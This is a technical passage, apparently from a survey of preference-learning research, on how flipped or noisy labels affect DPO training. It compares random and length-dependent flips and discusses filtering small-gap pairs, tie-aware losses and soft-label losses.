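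The RW-DPO simulations compare the two cases. Each pair had several features, and the error was the angle between the true preference direction (the correct relative weights of the features) and the direction that DPO learned. With clean labels, the error was about 9 degrees. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, it was 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees when flips depended on an irrelevant feature with a skewed distribution. Random flips made the estimate less precise without pulling it in a particular direction, while feature-dependent flips pulled it towards the irrelevant feature. At a flip rate of 40%, none of the methods tested recovered the true direction.

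### Checks on a training run

A developer can deliberately reverse a few labels in a real dataset with little harm. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, 200 random flips raise the flip rate by at most 1 percentage point. After training, the developer compares the share of these flipped pairs that the model orders by the false label with the model's error rate on held-out pairs. With 200 flips, the share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the check can detect substantial memorisation but not its first signs. The margins used to determine the model's ordering should come from the final model, because margins logged during the first epoch were mostly computed before the model could have memorised the pairs.

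Planted flips are less useful for near-ties, because the original labels are already close to arbitrary. A better test is to compare how often the model agrees with the labels on training pairs and on held-out pairs with similarly small score gaps. If it agrees with 85% of the training labels and 53% of the held-out ones, it has memorised a large share of the near-ties. The same comparison on pairs with large gaps shows whether the memorisation is confined to small gaps.

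Accuracy on a trusted held-out set, measured at several checkpoints, can show when further training stops helping. The set needs to be large because with 2,000 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is about 1 point, more than the 0.9-point decline in the two-epoch experiment above. Testing every checkpoint on the same pairs cancels some of this error. If 20% of the held-out labels are randomly flipped, a true decline of 1 point appears as only 0.6 points.

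Rescoring a sample of training pairs tests their labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* uses a small trusted set of 256 pairs of forum-post summaries and 512 pairs of assistant conversations from the training data. Three language models judged each pair, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three disagreed with it. Requiring unanimity avoids many false corrections, but it leaves some wrong labels in place and can't remove a bias that all three judges share.

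With a random sample of 256 pairs, the developer can estimate a disagreement rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.5 points. To find errors to fix, the developer should also rescore the pairs whose labels differ most strongly from the model's predictions. If this flagging is as precise as RW-DPO's at a 20% flip rate, 256 flagged pairs would include about 100 flips, compared with about 50 in a random sample. But the developer can't use flagged pairs to estimate the flip rate of the whole dataset, because flips are more common among them.

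Developers can also reverse a group of suspicious labels, retrain and see whether the model improves. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) did this with the 20% of pairs that had the lowest preference strength, which it estimated from the scores of several reward models. Training on the original labels of those pairs had made a reward model worse, and reversing them helped. This suggests that more than half of those labels were wrong, because reversing arbitrary labels on near-ties would have left them just as arbitrary.

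Finding a bias requires labels that don't share it. To test whether a model favours longer responses, a developer can ask people to judge a sample of pairs while ignoring length. The developer can then compare the model's accuracy when the better response is longer and when it is shorter. If accuracy is 80% in the first case and 50% in the second, the model probably favours length. The developer can also add sentences that carry no information to some responses and see whether the model's implicit reward rises.

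Tests of any method that flags or corrects labels should also measure the share of clean pairs it wrongly flags or changes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* recommends reporting this rate whenever researchers flip labels on purpose, and notes that papers routinely leave it out. A method may find nearly every flip only because it flags a large part of the dataset. In the simulations with clear-cut flips, one older statistical method found 99% of them but also flagged 35% of the clean pairs.

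## How performance falls as wrong labels increase

To measure how wrong labels affect performance, researchers take a dataset whose labels they treat as correct, flip a chosen share of them, train a model on the result and test it. The effect they find depends on which pairs they flip and how they measure performance.

### A curve that steepens near one half

Gao and colleagues covered the widest range of flip rates, from zero to 50%. Their 2024 experiment used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small by current standards. They first trained it to summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) or to reply as an assistant (Anthropic-Helpful). They then sampled eight responses from it for each prompt and grouped them at random into four pairs. An 11-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences for the same task, supplied the ranking they treated as true. They flipped labels either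 at random or with gap-dependent noise (logistic or Gaussian), trained with DPO at β = 0.5, and ran each setting with 5 to 10 different seeds.

The experiment used the trusted reward model to measure the trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training. Raising the flip rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Training on pure noise was therefore worse than no preference training.

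At equal flip rates, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in their effect on performance. A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model (a larger β) generally did not reduce the harm and sometimes increased it. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made performance much worse.

The same reward model defined the correct labels and scored the outputs, so the scoring added no noise to the win rates, unlike in real evaluations. The researchers also tested only DPO on one small model, with one kind of noise at a time.

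### Win rates for newer models

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* measures win rates against a harder baseline, DPO trained for two epochs on the original labels, so 50% means that the flipped labels did no harm. The model and data are the same as in its accuracy experiment in the previous section. A reward model judged the outputs on 2,000 prompts, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

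| DPO training | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 37.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| Two epochs | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

After two epochs, the first two 10-point increases in the share of wrong labels each lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and the third lowered it by 7. These drops can't be compared directly with those of Gao and colleagues, because a model that loses narrowly to clean-label DPO may still easily beat a model with no preference training.

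Over the same range, the win rate fell by 15 points but preference accuracy fell by only 1.4, so the model still ordered held-out pairs almost as well as before. One explanation is that the flips mainly slowed the model's learning. Because flipped labels cancel correct ones, an epoch at flip rate ε has roughly the same net effect on the model as 1 − 2ε of a clean epoch. Two epochs with 30% of labels flipped would then equal 0.8 of a clean epoch. The next table sorts all eight settings by their equivalent number of clean epochs.

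| Training | Equivalent clean epochs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch, 30% flipped | 0.4 | 26.4% |
| One epoch, 20% flipped | 0.6 | 30.1% |
| One epoch, 10% flipped | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| Two epochs, 30% flipped | 0.8 | 34.5% |
| One epoch, no flips | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| Two epochs, 20% flipped | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| Two epochs, 10% flipped | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| Two epochs, no flips | 2.0 | 50.0% |

The win rates rise smoothly, and the two settings equivalent to 0.8 of a clean epoch differ by less than a point. So in these runs, flipping labels lowered the win rate about as much as stopping earlier on clean ones. This would also explain the steady accuracy, since a model that has changed less in training has smaller margins, but most of them still have the right sign.

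If the explanation is right, longer training should recover some of the loss, until the model starts to memorise the flipped labels. This inference rests on eight averages, all from one small model. That model's win rate was still improving between the first and second epochs of clean training, and a model that had already reached its peak win rate might respond to flipped labels quite differently.

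Wrong labels also hurt a larger model, Mistral-7B. *Learning Where It Matters* trained it on UltraFeedback using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.8% to 24.6%. Its length-controlled win rate, which corrects for response length, fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. Three more runs on the original labels had length-controlled win rates between 30.4% and 33.0%, so the 7-point drop is well outside the variation between seeds.

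### Why the first flips cost little

The simple learner from the section on flip rates shows where the bend in the curve comes from. Suppose each response has 512 features. The better response in a pair differs from the worse one by a shared direction of length s, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1 in every feature. The learner averages the differences between chosen and rejected responses over N pairs and uses the average to order new pairs. Random flips shrink the shared part of the average to (1 − 2ε)·s, while the leftover random variation has a length of about √(512/N). The learner's accuracy on new pairs is then approximately

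Φ( (1 − 2ε)·s² / √((1 − 2ε)²·s² + 512/N) ).

The factor 1 − 2ε cancels and accuracy stays near Φ(s) as long as the shared part is much larger than the leftover variation. Accuracy falls once flipped labels shrink the shared part to about the size of that variation.

| Data | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well separated (s = 3), 2,000 pairs | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
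| Well separated (s = 3), 200 pairs | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 85.4% | 71.0% |
| Poorly separated (s = 1), 2,000 pairs | 81.4% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 73.2% | 64.3% | 57.7% |

All three rows reach 50% at a flip rate of 50%. With better data, performance starts to fall at a higher flip rate, so it has to fall more steeply to reach the same point.

Im and Li prove a result of this kind for DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. Besides the two clusters of prompts described earlier, they assume that every prompt has the same two answers, each a single token, and that each answer is correct for half the prompts. The prompts' representations are d-dimensional vectors of fixed length, and each cluster follows the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. The clusters' centres must be far enough apart, and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor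 of its starting value.

If the random flip rate is also below the threshold given earlier, the share of new pairs that the model orders wrongly is, with high probability, at most

c · exp(−d·γ² / (5·(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. With 512 dimensions and γ = 1, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵. With γ = 1/8 it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing.

The threshold also depends on γ. Its distance from one half is proportional to (2 + γ)/γ, which is 3 at γ = 1 and 17 at γ = 1/8. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the guarantee therefore requires about 32 times as many pairs for the looser data (γ = 1/8) as for data with γ = 1 at the same flip rate. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate a safe flip rate for a real dataset.

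Im and Li also show that the average error is exactly one half at a flip rate of 50%, and that the curve has an inflection point there. Flipping 60% of labels is the same as flipping 40% and swapping the names of the two answers, so the error at 60% is one minus the error at 40%. This symmetry makes the curve nearly straight around the midpoint.

Im and Li checked these predictions in simulations with 512 dimensions. As predicted, tighter clusters and more data kept accuracy high up to larger flip rates. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or do not fit a given trait. They chose two traits based on how far apart the model's average representations of matching and non-matching statements were. The distance was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between parties who cannot communicate) and 5.1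 for "desire to remove safety precautions". They trained for two epochs at flip rates from 0 to 50% and averaged ten runs at each rate.

Accuracy on the well-separated trait held up at higher flip rates, then fell more steeply as the rate neared one half. On the other trait, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. All three losses showed this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which separated both traits more widely, was least affected by flipped labels, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which separated them least, was most affected. Beyond a certain point, wider separation helped only slightly.

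These experiments support the shape of the curve, but only on a task close to the one in the theorem. The model learns to tell two sets of statements apart, whereas in ordinary preference training it compares long responses that differ in many ways. The three models also differ in size and previous training, so separation may not be the only reason for their different results. Before training, a developer can measure with little computation how far apart a model's representations of chosen and rejected responses are. Im and Li suggest using a method designed for noisy labels when these representations are close together.

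The theorem may also explain why the T5 model still benefited at a flip rate of 45%. Four pairs for each of the 93,000 TL;DR training examples would make about 370,000 pairs. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, at 45% these would be equivalent to about 3,700 clean pairs, which could still be enough to improve a summariser.

### Random and length-dependent flips

Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when some pairs are more likely to be flipped than others. However, their proof limits only the number of flips and doesn't account for whether they all favour the same feature. *Learning Where It Matters* tested flips of this kind by training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's HH conversations, with labels flipped either at random or to make the data favour shorter answers. The table gives preference accuracy on the test set.

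| Kind of flip | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Length-dependent | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

With random flips, the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing even at a flip rate of 40%. With length-dependent flips, it lost nearly all of that advantage at 10%. The slight recovery at 20% and 30% is probably variation between runs, since more wrong labels should not help. Variation of that size makes the exact figures uncertain, but it doesn't explain the difference of more than 10 points between the two kinds of flips at 10%.

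Flips that all count against the same feature do more damage than random flips, which are spread across every feature and mostly cancel. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, and a model has learned to use length as a weak clue to quality. Flipping 10% of labels at random leaves 58% of them favouring the longer response. If the same number of flips falls only on pairs where the longer response was chosen, the share drops to 50% and length no longer helps predict the label. With 20% flipped this way, only 40% of labels favour the longer response, so the model learns to prefer shorter ones. At flip rates of 20% or more, accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing, even with a loss designed for noisy labels.

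Label flips that depend on a feature don't always distort what the model learns. In the simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the distortion described earlier appeared only when the features had a skewed distribution. The error in the learned direction then rose from 16 degrees at a flip rate of 10% to 58 degrees at 40%. When the features were Gaussian, DPO learned a direction no worse than with random flips, because the flips favoured responses with the irrelevant feature about as often as responses without it. Their effects therefore cancelled, which wouldn't happen with a judge that always adds points for length.

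### Mathematics, code and safety

Developers can check mathematics answers and run programs, so these tasks show whether noisy comparisons damage a model's real ability and not only a judge's opinion of it. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied errors more natural than injected flips by having a small model supervise a larger one. The small model first wrote example solutions for the larger one to imitate. A classifier built from the same small model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and DPO trained the larger model on the classifier's choices for several rounds.

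In all four settings, DPO added little or nothing to what the larger model had gained from imitation, and sometimes it reduced performance. Two settings used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B in one, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B in the other. In the third, Gemma 2B supervised Llama 3 70B on BIRD, where the model writes database queries that the researchers can run. The fourth used a mixture of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests.

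On GSM8K, the researchers replaced the classifier with an oracle that checked each answer against the correct one. DPO then improved the model, even when it had started from flawed solutions. This suggests the unreliable comparisons were the main obstacle.

DPO improved accuracy only within a narrow range of β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. A weak penalty let DPO follow the classifier's mistakes, which lowered accuracy, and a strong one kept the model from changing enough to correct the errors it had learned by imitation. A larger β didn't help in the T5 experiment, possibly because the errors there were of a different kind. Ye and colleagues argue that errors in their setting tend to be systematic, for example because the supervisor repeats the same faulty reasoning. Moving further from the starting model then means moving further in a wrong direction, which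 is less likely when labels are flipped at random.

They instead used the comparisons to edit the example solutions. They replaced an example with the larger model's own solution whenever the classifier preferred that solution, then retrained the model on the edited set. This improved performance in all four settings, and it also beat DPO when people working under time limits supplied the examples and comparisons. A wrong comparison in this method puts a worse example into the training set, but it doesn't push the model away from a good answer. These models are now old, and stronger supervisors should make fewer mistakes, though not necessarily less systematic ones.

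Checkable tasks also produce many ties, where both answers are right or both are wrong. If a model solves 40% of problems, two answers to the same problem will tie at least 52% of the time, and more often if some problems are much harder than others. If a classifier has to pick a winner in every pair, more than half of its labels will therefore contain no information about correctness, even if it never errs on the other pairs. A developer could use an automatic check to find the ties and leave them out.

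Automatic checks can introduce their own bias. If a set of tests never includes an empty list, it will always pass a program that crashes on one. If the developer then labels the faster of two passing programs as chosen, the faulty program may win because it skips the check for an empty list.

In safety training, the evidence comes from data whose labels may already contain errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, trained several models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled by which response is safer, without flipping any labels. A safety classifier judged 27% of Llama-3-8B's test responses unsafe after ordinary DPO, compared with 4% after training with a loss designed for noisy labels. Errors in the original labels may have caused most of that difference, but the modified loss also changes how much each pair affects training, which could help even with perfect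 labels.

Liu and colleagues also ran DPO on Pythia 2.8B for three epochs to track how much each pair contributed to the gradient. A small subset of pairs contributed a growing share of it, while held-out accuracy stagnated or fell. Mislabelled pairs could cause this, but so could difficult pairs with correct labels.

### Injected flips and real noise

Most of the experiments above flip labels at random, because random flips are easy to produce and the flip rate is known exactly. Real scoring noise mostly flips the labels of near-ties, where wrong labels should do less harm.

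For the simple learner, flipping 10% of labels through Gaussian scoring noise does as much damage as flipping 2% at random, 25% as much as 15%, and 45% as much as 42%. If the same held on the T5 curve, the win rate would be up to 10 points higher with Gaussian noise than with random flips at a flip rate of 25%, and perhaps 6 to 8 points higher at 45%. But Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of noise. Either near-tie flips harm a language model more than they harm the simple learner, or variation between seeds hid the difference. A developer therefore can't count on gap-dependent noise being mild.

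Wrong labels should do more damage than average when one response is clearly better, as may happen when an annotator clicks the wrong button. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* simulated such errors by reversing 5% or 10% of labels. The direction that DPO learned was off by 8.6 degrees, compared with 4.5 degrees when the labels were correct.

Tests with random flips can also understate the harm from wrong labels, because they leave out bias. In the Pythia experiment, 10% of length-dependent flips did more damage than 40% of random ones. If a developer measures a 10% disagreement rate and uses a random-flip curve to estimate the loss of accuracy, the estimate will be about one point. The actual loss could be more than ten times as large if the disagreements depend on length.

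Another problem is that the original labels already contain errors. Im and Li cite estimates that 25–30% of labels in Anthropic's HH data are noisy. If 25% are wrong at random, flipping another 10% raises the total only to 30%, because some of the flips correct existing errors. Flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The horizontal axis of a published curve, which shows only the added flips, therefore starts too low and covers too wide a range.

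Errors in the test labels also distort measured accuracy. If 25% of these labels are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 63.3% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 77%, and the 57.0% measured at 40% random flips corresponds to 64%. The true loss is then about 13 points, twice the measured loss of 6.3.

A developer who still has the original scores can run a more realistic test than flipping labels directly. The developer adds Gaussian noise to every score, with the standard deviation measured by repeated scoring, and computes new labels. At a reliability (R) of 0.5, this lowers R to one third and raises the flip rate from 25% to about 30%. The extra flips fall on the same kinds of pairs as the judge's own random errors, so the drop in performance shows how sensitive the model is to slightly more of its existing label noise. To test for bias, the developer can add a bonus for length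 to the scores and see how quickly performance falls as the bonus grows. This test needs an evaluation that doesn't reward length, because a judge that also favors length could report an improvement.

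## Whether to drop, keep or reweight pairs with small gaps

A developer who keeps the scores as well as the labels can drop the pairs with the smallest gaps, record them as ties, or keep them but give them less weight in the loss. The choice is difficult because small-gap pairs contain most of the flipped labels but also many of the fine distinctions that a good model has to learn.

### What a filter removes

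Suppose R = 0.5, so that scoring noise flips 25% of the labels on random pairs. The half of the pairs with the smaller observed gaps has a flip rate of 37.5% and contains three-quarters of all the flips. The other half has a flip rate of 12.5%. More generally, if the developer keeps only the share k of pairs with the largest observed gaps, the flip rate among them is k/4, because at R = 0.5 the chance that a pair's label is wrong is half the share of pairs with a larger observed gap, and that share averages k/2 among the pairs kept.

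A filter also discards correct labels. The simple learner from the section on flip rates, which averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, illustrates this tradeoff. Every pair adds about the same amount of random variation to the average, but a pair with a small gap adds little signal. The last column of the table gives the number of unfiltered pairs that would teach the learner as much as 100 pairs do after filtering.

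| Share of pairs dropped | Flip rate of the rest, R = 0.5 | Worth of 100 original pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100 |
| 20% | 20% | 117 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 127 |
| 80% | 5% | 97 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 67 |
| 97% | 0.8% | 30 |

The last column is the same at every R. The best filter drops 46% of the pairs, but dropping 30% to 60% is nearly as good. Keeping every pair and weighting each by its observed gap works better still, making 100 pairs as useful as 157 equally weighted ones.

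A model often learns different things from small-gap and large-gap pairs, which these figures don't account for. A model that already explains correctly why bread rises learns little from a pair whose rejected response says that bread rises because it is hot. It may learn more from a pair of correct explanations, one slightly clearer about what the yeast does.

Filtering also changes which prompts and responses remain. Prompts with one short correct answer lose most of their pairs, as do prompts so hard that every response fails. The rejected responses that remain are also worse on average. When Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 points on a 0-to-6 scale, the average score of the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92.

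Some gaps are small because the judge missed a real difference in quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. A judge model with a general grading prompt gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments from several languages. When the same judge checked specific requirements, such as whether the translation was accurate, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0. A filter based on the general scores would have discarded this pair as a tie.

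### How much a close comparison can teach

Statistics offers an argument for keeping near-ties. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label on a pair with true gap d provides

σ(d) · (1 − σ(d))

units of Fisher information about d, a measure of how precisely repeated labels would determine the gap. It is highest at d = 0, where it equals 0.25. At a gap of 5 it is only 0.0066, because the better response nearly always wins and another win reveals almost nothing. With 100 labels on one pair, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.2 at a true gap of 0.1 and 1.2 at a true gap of 5.

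A developer wants to know what makes responses good, not the exact gap in one pair. Suppose quality is a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity, and the model has to learn the two weights. The information that a label provides about the accuracy weight is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) times the square of the difference in accuracy, where d is the gap in quality and σ is the logistic function. If response A is 2 points more accurate, response B is 2 points clearer and the weights are equal, then d = 0 and the label provides 0.25 × 2² = 1 unit of information. If the differences are 0.02 points instead, d is still 0, but the label provides only 0.0001 units because the responses are nearly identical.

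A near-tie is useful when each response has a real advantage and the two advantages roughly cancel. An overall score can't distinguish such a pair from two copies of the same answer, but scores on separate criteria can. The checklist method uses these scores to keep the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single criterion.

The information formula and the table above, where small-gap pairs mostly add random variation, seem to disagree because they compare different kinds of pairs. The formula compares pairs whose responses differ equally in their features. In the table, pairs with larger gaps usually differ more in the features that determine quality, so their labels are more useful to a learner that starts with no knowledge. A model trained with DPO resembles that learner in its first steps, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the model ranks the pairs with a clear winner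 correctly, it has more to learn from close comparisons, if their labels are right more often than chance.

### Filtering experiments

Gao and colleagues also tested filtering in their label-noise experiments on a small summarisation and dialogue model. They converted each pair's true gap into a confidence, σ(gap), and dropped pairs below a threshold without replacing them. A threshold of 0.5 keeps every pair. At 0.8 a pair needs a gap of at least 1.39, and at 0.99 it needs a gap of at least 4.6.

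Filtering at a threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but still significantly improved the win rate under both kinds of gap-dependent noise, at every flip rate and on both tasks. It did not help against random flips, which are as common on large gaps as on small ones, so filtering shrank the dataset without lowering the flip rate. A threshold of 0.99 reduced performance under every kind of noise.

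The Gaussian fit from the section on flip rates suggests that, on the summarisation data with a 20% flip rate, a threshold of 0.8 would remove about half of the pairs and 82% of the flips, lowering the flip rate to 7%. A threshold of 0.99 would keep only about 3% of the pairs. In the table above, a cut that deep makes 100 pairs worth 30, so the harm is unsurprising.

The researchers filtered with the reward model that defined the true gaps, which no developer has. With Gaussian noise, this advantage is smaller than it seems, because they used only the size of the true gap and not its sign, which would have identified every flip. If true gaps and noise are both Gaussian, a filter on the noisy gap that keeps the same share of pairs leaves exactly the same flip rate, because the true and observed gaps, once rescaled, are interchangeable in the calculation. Applying the same threshold of 1.39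 to the noisy gaps would instead keep 60% of the pairs, with 9% of their labels flipped.

Filtering pairs by true reward would work better than filtering by a noisy score when the judge is biased or when reliability differs between prompts. If every response to a prompt is equally good, filtering by true reward removes all of that prompt's pairs, while filtering by a noisy score keeps the pairs whose scores differ enough by chance.

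*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compared two filters for dropping pairs with small gaps. The researchers sampled two responses to each of about 130,000 prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had a model ten times larger score them. One filter ranked pairs by their gap in overall score and the other by their largest gap on any criterion. When the researchers dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs, the choice of filter made almost no difference. When they dropped 90%, performance on two instruction-following tests fell sharply with either filter. The paper concludes that some harder pairs are worth keeping.

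Undertraining could also explain that fall. Training used batches of 1,024 pairs for two epochs, so a model trained on a tenth of 130,000 pairs would get only about 25 updates, while one trained on 60% of them would get about 150. The experiment therefore can't show whether the fall came from a lack of difficult pairs or a lack of training.

Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum gap in a method that trains in three rounds and collects new responses before each one. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had GPT-4o score the responses, and measured the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.

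| Minimum score gap | Pairs selected | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 38.1% |

The five settings differ by at most 2.4 points. Each had one training run, and the standard error of a plain win rate in these evaluations was up to 1.9 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. All five beat the untrained model's 31.7%. The sweep doesn't test whether filtering itself helps, because even the loosest setting excluded pairs with equal scores, but Tsai and colleagues report that the original study of the method found filtering better than training on every pair.

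Training on 1,815 pairs worked about as well as training on 148,764, but performance in the checklist experiment fell sharply with about 13,000. With batches of 32, even the smallest set allowed more than 50 updates. About a third of its chosen responses also came from GPT-4o, a stronger model, so those pairs may have taught the model more than pairs of its own responses would have. Because of these differences, neither experiment provides a general limit on how much data a developer can drop.

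A developer can test a filter more directly by training one model on the filtered pairs and another on a random subset of the same size. If the filtered pairs give a better model, the choice of pairs matters. A third run on all the pairs shows whether deleting any was worthwhile. All the runs should use the same number of updates, and each comparison needs several seeds, since the differences are likely to be a few points at most.

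### Recording close pairs as ties

A developer can label a close pair a tie instead of dropping it. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested training on such pairs with ordinary labels and with a loss that treats them as ties.

For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summarisation, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO once and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied.

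Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the chosen one, lowered performance on all three tasks and kept the trained model closer to the reference model. If a pair is a true tie, the ideal DPO margin is 0, so the ratio between the two responses' probabilities should stay the same as in the reference model. Half of the pairs in the translation data had this effect.

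The tied pairs also interfered with learning from the clear ones. During one epoch of training on Chinese to English, margins on the clear pairs rose much less than they did without the ties, while margins on the tied pairs barely moved. The model did not fit the arbitrary labels in one pass, which is mildly reassuring about memorisation, but these labels still made it worse.

To use ties properly, the loss needs a probability for them. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics literature. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive differences smaller than a threshold α. With z as the DPO margin and ν = e^α,

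P(chosen response wins) = σ(z − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · σ(z − α) · σ(−z − α).

The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' chances of winning:

P(chosen response wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z) + 2ν·e^(−z/2))

P(tie) = 2ν·e^(−z/2) · P(chosen response wins).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. The researchers chose ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that two equal responses tie half of the time in both models. The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded outcome. On a tied pair, it pulls the margin towards 0 from either side. At a margin of z = 2, the pull is −0.67 with Rao–Kupper and −0.23 with Davidson, whereas DPO would keep pushing the margin up with a weight of 0.12.

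With these losses, adding ties no longer reduced performance. The models did about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers then measured margins on new pairs from another Chinese–English test set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these margins at β = 0.1.

| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
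|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The top row shows a drawback of dropping close pairs. The model trained only on clear pairs often produced margins of 10 or more, in either direction, between translations of nearly equal quality. A developer who uses these margins to rank new responses would get confident but arbitrary rankings of near-ties. If only the quality of the model's own output matters, this experiment gives little reason to add ties, since DPO on clear pairs performed just as well.

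The tied translations were an extreme case because the closest two of 32 candidates usually have almost identical scores, so their labels contain hardly any information. Pairs with larger gaps that are still below the noise floor are more useful, and labelling them all as ties would discard the weak signal in their labels.

### Losses that use the size of the gap

The label need not be all or nothing. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, turn the observed gap g into a soft label, p = σ(γ·g), where γ sets how quickly confidence grows with the gap. The loss is

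−[p · log σ(z) + (1 − p) · log σ(−z)].

The loss is lowest when z = γ·g, so every pair has a finite target proportional to its gap. In the paper's example, a poem that scores 10 gets a soft label of about 0.95 against a poem that scores 1, and about 0.7 against one that scores 7. Every soft label approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 0, and the loss approaches ordinary DPO as γ grows without limit.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the soft label to shrink the margin inside the loss:

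−log σ((2p − 1) · z).

At p = 0.5 the loss is constant, so the pair has no effect on training. At p = 1 the loss is the same as DPO's.

Another approach requires a larger margin on pairs with larger gaps. The loss is −log σ(z − Δ), where the offset Δ grows with the gap. ODPO, an earlier method that Chen, Yang and colleagues discuss, uses such an offset. If Δ is the same for every pair, the loss equals the Rao–Kupper loss for wins. A developer can also multiply the ordinary loss by a weight w that depends on the gap, which gives −w · log σ(z).

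The table applies these losses to the bread example, with γ = 1, Δ = g and w = g/5. The clear win has a gap of 5. The near-tie has a gap of 0.1, which gives it a soft label of 0.525.

| Loss | Near-tie, pull at z = 0 | Near-tie, pull at z = 2 | Clear win, pull at z = 0 | Best margin for the near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.50 | infinite |
| Soft label | 0.025 | −0.36 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
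| Geometric averaging | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.49 | infinite |
| Required margin | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.99 | infinite |
| Weight proportional to gap | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.50 | infinite |

At the first step, soft labels and geometric averaging both give the near-tie about a twentieth of the clear win's pull. But if training on other pairs later raises the near-tie's margin to 2, the soft label pulls it back towards 0.1, while geometric averaging keeps pushing it up very gently. The required margin mainly increases the pull of clear wins and does little about near-ties, which still pull slightly harder than they do under DPO.

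*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that pulling margins back can harm a model's writing. If two responses are equally good, there may be no reason to change either probability to balance them. The paper illustrates the problem with 100 possible actions and training data concentrated around two of them, one of which has a low reward. A model trained with soft labels learned the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed in the low-reward region where the data were dense. DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to better actions, partly by exaggerating the differences in reward. A weaker KL penalty might achieve the same with accurate soft labels.

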